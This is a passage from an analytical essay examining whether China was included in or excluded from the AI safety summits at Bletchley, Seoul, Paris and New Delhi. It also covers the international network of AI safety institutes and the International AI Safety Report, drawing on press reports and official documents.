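Signing required very little of China. The declaration placed special responsibility for safety on the developers of frontier models, which in late 2023 were mostly American companies. Jeffrey Ding, a China specialist, told Henshall that Baidu's chatbot still lagged behind ChatGPT, which sometimes did better even on prompts in Chinese. Beijing did accept that a British summit, rather than the United Nations, could be a proper place to discuss AI risk. This was a concession, because Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre, but it could easily take this back by not signing the next text.

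In return, China gained standing. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions Xi's initiative in a list of international efforts that also includes the G20 and the African Union's planned AI strategy. The summary doesn't endorse the initiative, but *huayuquan*, or discourse power, comes partly from getting one's own proposals into other people's documents. China could also nominate an expert to advise on the scientific report that Britain commissioned at the summit. Xinhua reported that the Chinese delegation planned bilateral talks with other countries during the summit.

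The British side treated China's attendance as a favour. Donelan called it a "massive" gesture, according to *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023), a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. This counts against the strong version of the containment reading, because a government that wanted to shut China out would be unlikely to thank it for coming. It has less bearing on the layered version, because nothing China gained on the first day gave it access to advanced models, companies' safety tests or the chips needed to train a rival system.

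### Was China there on the second day?

Most reports on 2 November said that China did not attend the summit's second day. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues wrote for Reuters that the day's talks had not included Chinese representatives. Another story that day, *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, said China "was not present on Thursday". Kinnard (2023) reported the same for the Associated Press in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, adding that the second day was for countries that Britain described as having "shared values".

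China's science ministry contradicted them a day later, telling Reuters that Wu had been present on the Thursday. *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (Reuters, 2023) reported that he had attended a top-level ministerial meeting. Britain had not listed China among the like-minded participants, and Wu was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Asked why, the ministry told reporters to contact the British. A British government spokesperson declined to comment on the participation of individual countries.

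Wu was very probably at Bletchley on the Thursday. The ministry had an interest in saying so, since it would not have wanted people to think Britain had sent its vice minister home early, but Britain could have denied the claim and did not. *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England* (Xing, 2023) reported on the first day, before there was any dispute, that Wu was leading a delegation to the two-day summit. Horsfall, in the South China Morning Post, also reported Chinese officials attending both days, but added that they were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks.

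The reports are inconsistent about which meeting Wu attended. The Reuters headline refers to a leaders' meeting, but the story refers to a ministerial one and then describes the meeting that Sunak chaired. Hall and Ray place Wu in the "closed-door government leaders' meetings". The October programme had announced two meetings. Sunak would convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, and "in parallel" Donelan would reconvene her international counterparts to agree next steps.

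Donelan's meeting is a much better fit for Wu, a vice minister for technology, because she was roughly his counterpart and Sunak was not. The Chair's Summary says that "Digital Ministers" committed to working together on the scientific report, and that the countries attending agreed on 2 November to support it. Sunak said that "the whole international community" had agreed to it that day. His statement makes much more sense if Wu was meeting with the other ministers than if China had already left.

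The evidence suggests that China's vice minister was not with Sunak at either session. The National's list of governments expected at the first session includes the United States, the EU, France, Germany, Italy and Australia, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video, but not China. The list may be incomplete, since it also leaves out Canada, which took part in the testing talks. Cuéllar attended the later session, the final closed meeting, with AI company heads and leaders including Sunak, Harris, Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. He wrote that one of the hardest questions there was how best to engage other countries, "including China", which the participants probably would not have discussed in front of the vice minister.

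Wu's absence from Thursday's photograph adds little to the evidence. A caption in Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows that the ministers had already posed for a "family photo" with Donelan on Wednesday. If Thursday's photograph was of the leaders' group, Wu's absence shows only that he was not in that group.

Wu therefore most likely attended Donelan's meeting and neither of Sunak's. No published source places him at Donelan's meeting, and an attendance list could still disprove this account. But it is the only one that fits both the Chinese ministry's claim and the British documents, and it would mean that Hall and Ray made only a small mistake about which meeting it was.

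### The testing agreement

Sunak's second session produced the document that mattered most to the layered version of the containment reading. In it, ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed testing of new models by governments as well as by the companies themselves. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the French firm Mistral AI. Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit, but neither is on the list.

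According to the text, which the UK government published as a chair's statement, governments should make sure that outsiders test frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release, for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. The governments plan to develop best practices together, explore lending each other staff, arrange joint research and work towards shared testing methods and, in due course, shared standards. They would share results, when it was safe, with other countries where a company was going to deploy the model.

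These promises are also soft, with qualifiers such as "plan to" and "depending on their circumstances". Some participants were keener than others. In a UK government press release (2023), Singapore announced a direct partnership with Britain's new AI Safety Institute and Raimondo promised to work with it "in lockstep", while Germany said that it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's foundation. Unlike the declaration, the agreement also included the companies that owned the models, and they agreed to deepen the privileged access that Britain already had.

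Joining would not automatically have given China that access, because the companies had granted it to Britain and not to every government on the list. But China did miss out on the early work on methods and standards, so its concern about others writing the rules had a concrete basis.

Under the statement, governments will work with others that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". China plainly had the capabilities, so the condition that excluded it was aligned interests. The group included Singapore, South Korea and Australia, so it was not limited to Western countries or the G7. The participants also said they would look to expand their cooperation to further countries, which a defender of the agreement can cite as evidence that others could join. Whether China could join depended on who would decide that interests were aligned.

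Some accounts give the agreement far more members than it had. Cuéllar wrote that 28 governments, including China, Brazil, India and Indonesia, had signed up to testing before release. The official list contradicts him, and he seems to have confused the agreement with the declaration. British ministers made that mistake easy in their report to MPs. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) credits "an unprecedented range of attendees" with measures including joint testing, and only later separates the scientific report, which all countries welcomed, from the commitments made by "participating countries".

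### Exclusion, refusal or rank

Three explanations circulated at the time for China's absence from the testing agreement: Britain kept China out, China declined to join, or Wu was too junior.

The evidence is strongest for exclusion by the host. Reuters reported that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV on the summit's first day that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". In September he had told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" the nature of China's participation, so by November he was describing a considered decision. When reporters asked Sunak why he had not invited China to discuss testing, he did not deny it. According to Sandle and colleagues, he defended the partial invitation as consistent with engaging China while guarding against risks.

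It is possible that China refused to back the agreement, but there is almost no evidence that it did. Reuters mentioned speculation that Britain wanted to show a united front and that China did not back the agreement. China's science ministry declined to say why China had not agreed. But China could have refused only if it had been offered the agreement, and neither government has been reported as saying it was. The document also records what the participants in one session said, so a country outside that session would not normally appear in it.

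State testing of AI was not new to Beijing either. Xi's initiative had called for it, and Concordia AI reported that in October a Chinese standards committee had drafted rules requiring providers to test a chatbot on 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Those tests mainly covered political content, discrimination and privacy rather than biological weapons, and a government that runs them might still dislike a scheme designed by its rivals. China might well have turned the agreement down. But that is a guess, and it does not explain why China seems not to have been invited to join.

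Wu's rank explains only part of the arrangement. Harris, von der Leyen and Meloni all outranked him as a vice minister, and a host who cares about protocol might not seat him beside them or put him in their photograph. But the Chair's Summary describes the session as one of "world leaders and their deputies", along with company executives and civil society. The agreement names countries rather than people, so Britain could have added China without admitting Wu to the session. When asked, Dowden and Sunak talked about like-mindedness and risk, and neither mentioned rank.

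The evidence shows that Britain planned the smaller meeting without China and said so beforehand, but it doesn't establish why. Dowden's remark is consistent with both a wish to protect sensitive work and a wish to keep a lead.

Wu's unannounced second day fits less well with the idea that Britain wanted China only for show. In that case, Britain would have had good reason to publicize his presence on the Thursday, when the leaders and most of the cameras were there. Instead, it apparently let him into a working meeting of ministers and then would not confirm his attendance. This may have been because of Sunak's critics at home, since Truss and Duncan Smith had objected to far less. The spokesperson may also just have been following a rule against discussing individual delegations.

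## Seoul, the institute network and the scientific report

The ten governments and the EU that met without China on Bletchley's second day held another session of their own at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where they agreed to link their state-backed AI safety institutes. Eight of the ten, with the EU and Kenya, have run a network of such institutes since November 2024, and China has never belonged to it. Over the same period, experts from Chinese institutions have helped to write and review the International AI Safety Report, which also came out of Bletchley.

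### Two sessions at Seoul

Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired the leaders' session by video on 21 May, and ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an account from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the hosts reused the Bletchley guest list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

All ten governments and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration at the leaders' session. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they acknowledged the outcome of the testing session at Bletchley. In the declaration, they supported the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and called for cooperation to protect "democratic values". Beijing might well have refused to sign that, but it had no seat at the session and never had to decide. The leaders promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations around AI governance".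 The word "conversations" fits the layered version of the containment reading, under which conversations are what China would get, though a single word in a diplomatic text is weak evidence.

China is not among the 27 countries listed on the statement from the ministers' meeting, in either the Australian government's copy or the one from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The UK government's press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, also leaves China out of its list of signatories. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says that Chinese representatives and companies "signed ministerial and business statements", which is wrong about the ministerial statement. The foundation counted officials from 28 countries at the meeting, which would fit 27 signatories plus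 China, so it may have assumed that everyone who attended had signed.

Neither the Chinese government nor the hosts seem to have explained publicly why China did not sign. The British press release says only that China attended in person and took part in that day's discussions on AI safety, and that Britain looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". Brazil and Ireland also joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul statement, so China's absence does not necessarily indicate a dispute.

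The text gives some hints. Ministers went much further than they had at Bletchley. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, for example because it could help terrorists obtain biological weapons or could evade human oversight by copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. They recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models developed in their own countries. They also planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines together, through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". China had no national institute at the time and no part in the leaders' plan to connect such institutes, so it had some reason to hesitate.

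But little in the statement seems meant to keep China out. Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates signed it. The ministers left out the leaders' phrase about democratic values, and their thresholds resemble the testing by level of risk that Beijing had proposed in its initiative.

Beijing probably declined to sign or could not get approval in time. The hosts had Chinese delegates in the room and said afterwards that they wanted to keep working with them, so it isn't clear why they would have barred China from a text that 27 very different governments supported. This is an inference, because the public record would look the same if the other governments had settled the draft beforehand and offered it to China as it stood. But if Beijing did decline, its missing signature counts somewhat against the layered version, since the ministers were arranging practical work on tests and thresholds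 at a meeting that China could attend.

### The Chinese companies that signed

On 21 May the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. The only Chinese company among them was Zhipu AI, a start-up with the third-largest share of the Chinese market for language models sold to businesses, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie considered the absence of other Chinese developers a substantial limitation of the scheme. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to three Chinese companies out of twenty.

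Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such frameworks, none of them Chinese, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's undated *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the three Chinese signatories among those yet to publish, alongside France's Mistral AI, the American company Inflection AI and an institute from the United Arab Emirates.

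Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic version of the commitments, which an industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had drawn up. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that seventeen signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese developers were therefore willing to make safety promises, but most preferred to make them in China.

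Zhipu's signature shows that the hosts were willing to put a Chinese developer on the same list as OpenAI and Google, which they had not done with the testing agreement at Bletchley. It also suggests that Beijing did not object, because a Chinese AI company would be unlikely to sign a pledge that foreign governments promoted if it knew its own government was opposed. But it is very weak evidence that the Chinese state was included, since the leaders met without China on the day Zhipu signed. The companies promised to disclose their safety plans and got no seat in any institute or access to anyone's tests in return. A suspicious Chinese reader could argue that Zhipu had accepted rules that others wrote, but the pledge contained few rules because each company was to set its own thresholds.

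### From a statement of intent to a network

The leaders' Statement of Intent from Seoul describes a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" but does not define a key partner. It lists things the partners might do together, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents, jointly creating evaluations and datasets, and setting up common technical resources. It also mentions "appropriate research security practices", which usually means stopping sensitive research from reaching rivals.

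In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest, two researchers on Chinese AI policy, wrote in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Chinese representatives had attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement containing this ambition. That is true, but it makes it sound as if China chose not to sign. The ambition appears in the leaders' statement, and the Chinese delegation attended only the ministers' meeting.

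Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced the network's launch at Seoul, and her department and the State Department hosted its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). She told the Associated Press that it was the "first get-down-to-work meeting" since the summits began (ABC News, *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*). The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was a member although it had not signed the Statement of Intent, while Germany and Italy, which had signed it, took part only through the EU.

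ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the United States was the network's first chair and that the members began with the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. In their mission statement, published by the Government of Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members described their institutes as technical organisations and said they were building on the Statement of Intent.

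Two months later the United States, the network's first chair, had a new president with other priorities. Singer and colleagues report that the founding director of the US institute resigned soon after Donald Trump took office, and that in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept many of its functions. The United States had promised the network $11 million, but $3.8 million was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration had largely dismantled.

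The network survived but dropped "safety" from its name. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Government bodies routinely say such things, but the statement does show that at least one member regards the network as a place to pursue national interests as well as science.

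The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which is written for independent organisations that test AI models. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. Anyone can download the guide. The membership had not changed since 2024.

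### Why China is not a member

Elmgren and Guest reported that the organisers did not invite China to San Francisco. Raimondo had said in September that officials were "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists", which Elmgren and Guest took to mean that some individual Chinese researchers might attend. No later invitation to the Chinese government or a Chinese institute has become public, so the network's members have probably not invited either since.

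In November 2024 China had several candidates for a national institute but no official one to send. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body that seemed to be seeking the national role. The Beijing body shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and had hosted the British institute for a meeting in October. Government-linked organisations such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology were already testing models. A foreign institute could find Chinese experts to talk to, but none had authority to speak for the country.

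China's lack of an institute may have made an invitation awkward, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the organisers invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institute either. The members were also flexible about what counted as an institute. The EU's representative was its AI Office, a regulator that does almost no research.

China may also have lacked an institute partly because it expected to be excluded from the network. In July 2024, two of its best-known computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, publicly called for China to set one up so that it could take part. But as Elmgren and Guest pointed out, it would have been embarrassing for Beijing to copy a Western model to join a Western-led network and then be refused entry. If Chinese officials thought Washington would block them, they had less reason to create an institute. Elmgren and Guest also give domestic reasons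 for the delay, including rivalry over who would run the institute and reluctance to follow a trend set by Britain and the United States. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each of these reasons mattered.

This explanation no longer holds after February 2025, when China gained a national counterpart. China's absence since then would be stronger evidence of exclusion if the network had let in India and several others. But it has admitted nobody since it was founded, whether because the members prefer a small group or because no one has applied. India announced its own institute in January 2025 and isn't on the 2026 list of members either. It is also unclear what China's new association could contribute, since Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it did not test models itself and seemed to have no dedicated staff or budget.

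### What reasons the members had

No member seems to have given an official reason for leaving China out. Raimondo's published remarks, if anything, support including it. She said "every country in the world" ought to be able to agree on the dangers of AI in nuclear weapons and bioterrorism and work together to prevent them.

The most detailed discussion of the members' likely motives comes from outside the governments, in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). The paper, written before the San Francisco meeting, says that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government, and notes American concerns that China would misuse AI. It also says that institutes could, at very little risk, share lessons about how to set themselves up, views on which models to test and for what, testing software, and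 definitions of an AI incident. They might want to withhold details of a model's architecture, or techniques for drawing out its full abilities, because a rival could use these to build more powerful systems. Test results about cyberattacks could involve national security. The paper suggests that some methods might have to stay among countries that already share intelligence, which would leave out several of the network's members.

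Adan and colleagues suggested dealing with this through tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and access to everything the network shared. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the material, and observers would contribute to particular projects. China could join as an associate, or the network could admit individual Chinese scientists and research centres as observers. Adan and colleagues compared this to Britain's partial invitation at Bletchley and offered it as a way to bring China closer than it was. The members have not adopted the proposal for China.

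The need to protect sensitive information is a good reason to keep China out of some of the network's work, but not all of it. Much of what went into the 2026 guide, such as how to choose a benchmark or keep a log, falls into the category that Adan and colleagues considered safe, and the members published it anyway. In an article for the same meeting, Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible about evaluations, with exceptions for matters such as chemical and biological data. Members could have invited a Chinese institute to the open part of the discussion and kept the rest to themselves.

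Politics, particularly in Washington, is probably why they didn't. Elmgren and Guest thought the United States was more likely than Britain to block China, and mentioned reports that some American officials had opposed inviting it to Bletchley. Singer and colleagues found American policymakers sceptical of technical cooperation, partly because they feared it would improve Chinese capabilities that have military uses. This fear is close to the motive alleged in the containment reading, although avoiding helping a rival's military AI is a narrower aim than slowing its AI in general.

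Other members have been less strict. Besides the British meeting in Beijing, Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The United States has put the academy on its Entity List of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. Even if the network has no Chinese member, individual members can still work with Chinese institutions. The differences between members make it hard to attribute a single purpose to the group.

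### The scientific report

China had a much easier way into the International AI Safety Report. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the scientific review it had commissioned at Bletchley. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the rules for producing it. Every country present at Bletchley could nominate one person to an expert advisory panel, so Britain had no say over who represented China. The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report, but Bengio, as chair, chooses the writers and has the final decision on scope and wording. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.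 The report may not recommend policies.

China nominated Yi Zeng, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, to the panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. According to Singer and colleagues, Zeng was on the panel for the 2025 edition, Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. Zeng is still China's nominee on the panel list updated in July 2025, and the American nominee is a Commerce Department lawyer.

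Zeng is again a named contributor to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). China is one of the 29 countries with a nominee on the panel, but the United States, the world's leading AI power, is not. The report's 24 senior advisers include Zhang and Andrew Yao, both of Tsinghua University, and Ng is again in the writing group.

Chinese participation was fairly limited beyond these names. Ng is the only one of the 24 people in the writing group whose listed employer is based in China. The companies that reviewed the draft included OpenAI, Anthropic, South Korea's Naver and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developer. It isn't known whether Bengio's team asked any to do so. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that the British institute also provides the secretariat until the participating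 countries agree on a permanent international home. However, these arrangements apply to every country, and there is no sign that China was treated differently from France or India. The state-run newspaper China Daily presented the 2026 edition as the work of experts from more than 30 countries and organisations, "including China", in its report on a Washington seminar about the edition (Xu, 2026, *Seminar discusses global challenges and the need for shared governance*).

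### Published knowledge and working relations

| | Institute network | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine countries and the EU, unchanged since 2024 | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD in 2026 |
| What they share | Testing methods, technical discussions and working contacts | A review of existing research |
| Who can read the results | Anyone, for the guidance that members publish | Anyone |
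| China | Never a member | Took part in both editions |
| United States | Founding member and first chair | Nominee on the July 2025 list, none in 2026 |

China gets very little from the review of existing research that it could not get otherwise. Chinese scientists can already read most of the underlying papers, and everyone can read the finished report. Zeng and his colleagues see the drafts early and have some influence over how the report describes the risks. This influence could matter, because the leaders who met without China at Seoul said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies". But since the report involves no secrets, the other governments gave up almost nothing by including China. China's inclusion is therefore good evidence against a policy of total exclusion, but it says little about whether those governments would share anything valuable.

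Outside the network, China can still read the published guidance, but it misses the arguments over drafts, the methods that members don't publish, and the personal contacts between technical staff that make it easier to call a foreign institute when something goes wrong. Over time it could also miss the chance to shape international standards, which the leaders at Seoul explicitly wanted to promote. For someone who thinks in terms of *huayuquan*, or discourse power, this is a loss even if every finished rule is public.

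It is much harder to argue that exclusion from the network slows Chinese AI development. The network does not give its members advanced models, so a seat would have given China about as much access to OpenAI's unreleased models as Kenya, a member, has. When OpenAI let outside governments examine its o1 model before release in September 2024, it gave access directly to the American and British institutes, two months before the network first met. Adan and colleagues advised against extending such access to the whole network, partly because companies would not want their secrets shared that widely.

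## Paris and New Delhi: China signs, and the United States and Britain refuse and then return

China was not listed as a signatory to the ministers' statement at Seoul. Nine months later it signed the main text of the AI Action Summit in Paris, and this time the United States and Britain refused. All three endorsed the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. By then governments had largely stopped using the summits to agree on how to test dangerous models, so there was much less for any of them to object to.

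### What China signed in Paris

Xi sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and a member of the Communist Party's Politburo, to Paris as his special representative, a more senior delegate than the vice minister China had sent to Bletchley. In a speech on 10 February, Zhang said that China had always taken part in AI governance "with a highly responsible attitude", according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). He presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as China's contribution, called for wider sharing of the benefits of AI, and invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. Xinhua's summary mentions security but no particular danger.

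President Emmanuel Macron received Zhang the same day. According to Xinhua, Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and said France held to "strategic autonomy", its term for not depending on other powers, including the United States. The next day Zhang stood in the group photograph with heads of state and government. Britain had left Wu Zhaohui out of the equivalent photograph at Bletchley, though Wu was much more junior.

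China signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which sets six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and better coordination of international governance (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories also reported that a group of founding members had launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and recognised a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

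The statement devotes very little space to severe risks. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". The statement contains no plan to test frontier models and none of the risk thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to have ready.

Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that China's signature surprised some observers. The declaration's text makes it less surprising. China had asked for open-source AI at Bletchley, and the declaration there included nothing on it, but the Paris signatories said their solutions focused on open models. They reaffirmed a commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the United Nations, Beijing's preferred forum. They also looked forward to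 the 2025 World AI Conference, which China hosts in Shanghai. France and India had their own reasons for wanting much of this, so the text doesn't show that Chinese negotiators wrote it. China also accepted the phrase "human rights based" and praise for a Seoul summit whose ministerial statement it had not signed.

The Canadian list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Other counts are slightly higher. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments plus the two unions, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64. Late signatures may explain the difference, but the Canadian list is the safest source because it names every signatory. It includes all ten countries that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley except Britain and the United States.

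### Why Britain and the United States refused

Both governments had time to consider the text. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU member states approved the statement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

Britain gave its fullest explanation in July, in a letter from a minister, Baroness Twycross, to another member of the House of Lords. Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that, on the day Britain declined to sign, Downing Street had also mentioned "opportunity and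 security" and denied following Washington's lead.

China's missing signature at Seoul is no better evidence of exclusion than Britain's at Paris. Delegates from both countries were present at the respective summits. Britain agreed with most of the Paris text but still did not sign, and nobody concluded that France had shut it out.

The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that American officials had objected to the wording. The best evidence of their thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February.

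Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (transcript in Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He mainly criticized Europe, objecting to the EU's rules on online content and privacy. He said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies, and promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips.

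Vance warned against working with authoritarian governments. He did not name China, but his examples, subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, pointed to it. CBS News quoted him as saying that such partnerships never pay off "in the long term", and Hallam reported his warning that they meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". CBS News also quoted him promising to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to stop adversaries from gaining AI capabilities that threatened Americans and others.

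A Chinese listener could reasonably take this as an open statement that Washington meant to stay ahead and keep some capabilities from China. Vance defended the protection of American chips, though the chip controls did not depend on the summits. He also dismissed AI safety in the same speech, which fits the containment reading less well. If American officials had valued safety talk mainly as a way to slow China down, they gave it up very easily.

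Britain refused because it thought the text too weak on security, while Vance complained mostly about too much regulation. Neither country gave China as its reason, although Vance's speech suggests that he would have welcomed other countries keeping their distance from China.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

China also used the Paris summit to present the China AI Safety and Development Association, known as CnAISDA. Its website was already online by 6 February, when DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) listed eight member bodies:

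- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

The association's launch on 11 February was an official side event of the summit. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, told the audience that the association was China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and would represent the Chinese side in dealings with institutes abroad, according to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Staff from American think tanks attended, as did Max Tegmark, who had warned in 2023 against leaving China out of Bletchley.

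The association's relation to the state is unclear. I-AIIG wrote that the members had set it up with the support of the Chinese government, and Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said the same in Paris. But no ministry has presented it as a government office. The last two bodies on the list do industrial and technical work close to government, and Singer and colleagues place the China Center for Information Industry Development under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They thought China's main economic planning agency might have backed the association, but could not confirm it. They also suggested that a network suited Beijing because it did not have to choose one of several rival institutions.

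The members seem to have designed it mainly for foreigners, since its website was only in English at launch. The English name puts safety before development and the Chinese name reverses the order, which Singer and colleagues took as a possible sign of different messages for different audiences. *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, published in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, called it a loose network with no secretariat or executive body.

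The association's proposals did have some substance. A document shared at the launch, which Singer and colleagues reprint, makes the United Nations the central platform for consultation but also gives national safety institutes an active role in discussing common risks and sharing good practice. It proposes early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and international exchange of research and technical tools. These proposals were closer to the Seoul ministers' plans than anything in the statement governments signed in Paris the same week.

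DigiChina reported that individual Chinese experts had attended some of the institute network's San Francisco meetings in November 2024, but not as members. The association gave the network a Chinese body to invite. Its loose structure is an unconvincing reason to refuse it, because Canada and France, both network members, also built their institutes from existing organisations. Its lack of staff and testing work is a better reason, though the other governments could have asked for one of the association's member bodies that do test models.

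The association therefore answers the formal objection fairly well and the practical one only in part. DigiChina expected that it might open the way to membership of the network but that opposition would persist, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its latest models. No invitation has become public, but the association has other foreign contacts. Tsinghua I-AIIG described a later workshop with more than 70 participants, including visitors from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and said the association would continue research on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Beijing may not wait for the network to invite it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world AI organisation China was planning would replace the association as China's main body for international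 engagement.

### New Delhi

The summits have no fixed membership and the host chooses who takes part, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*, so the decision to include China was India's. India invited around 140 countries. Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025) relayed Indian reports of China's official invitation at the end of December. India's consul general in Shanghai credited better relations with China since Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit there the previous August, according to NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*.

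Beijing went back to sending a vice minister of science and technology, this time Chen Jiachang. I-AIIG (2026) reported that Chen used his plenary remarks on 19 February to present Xi's initiative and promise support for AI in developing countries. The summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, and one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent".

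That remark probably applies better to the exhibition halls than to the negotiations. Liang Zheng, a vice dean at the Tsinghua institute, served as China's expert in the summit's working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency. I-AIIG says he joined several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents. This account comes from his own institute and doesn't list the recommendations India accepted. But it describes a Chinese expert working on a summit text before the summit, and nothing comparable has become public about Bletchley or Seoul.

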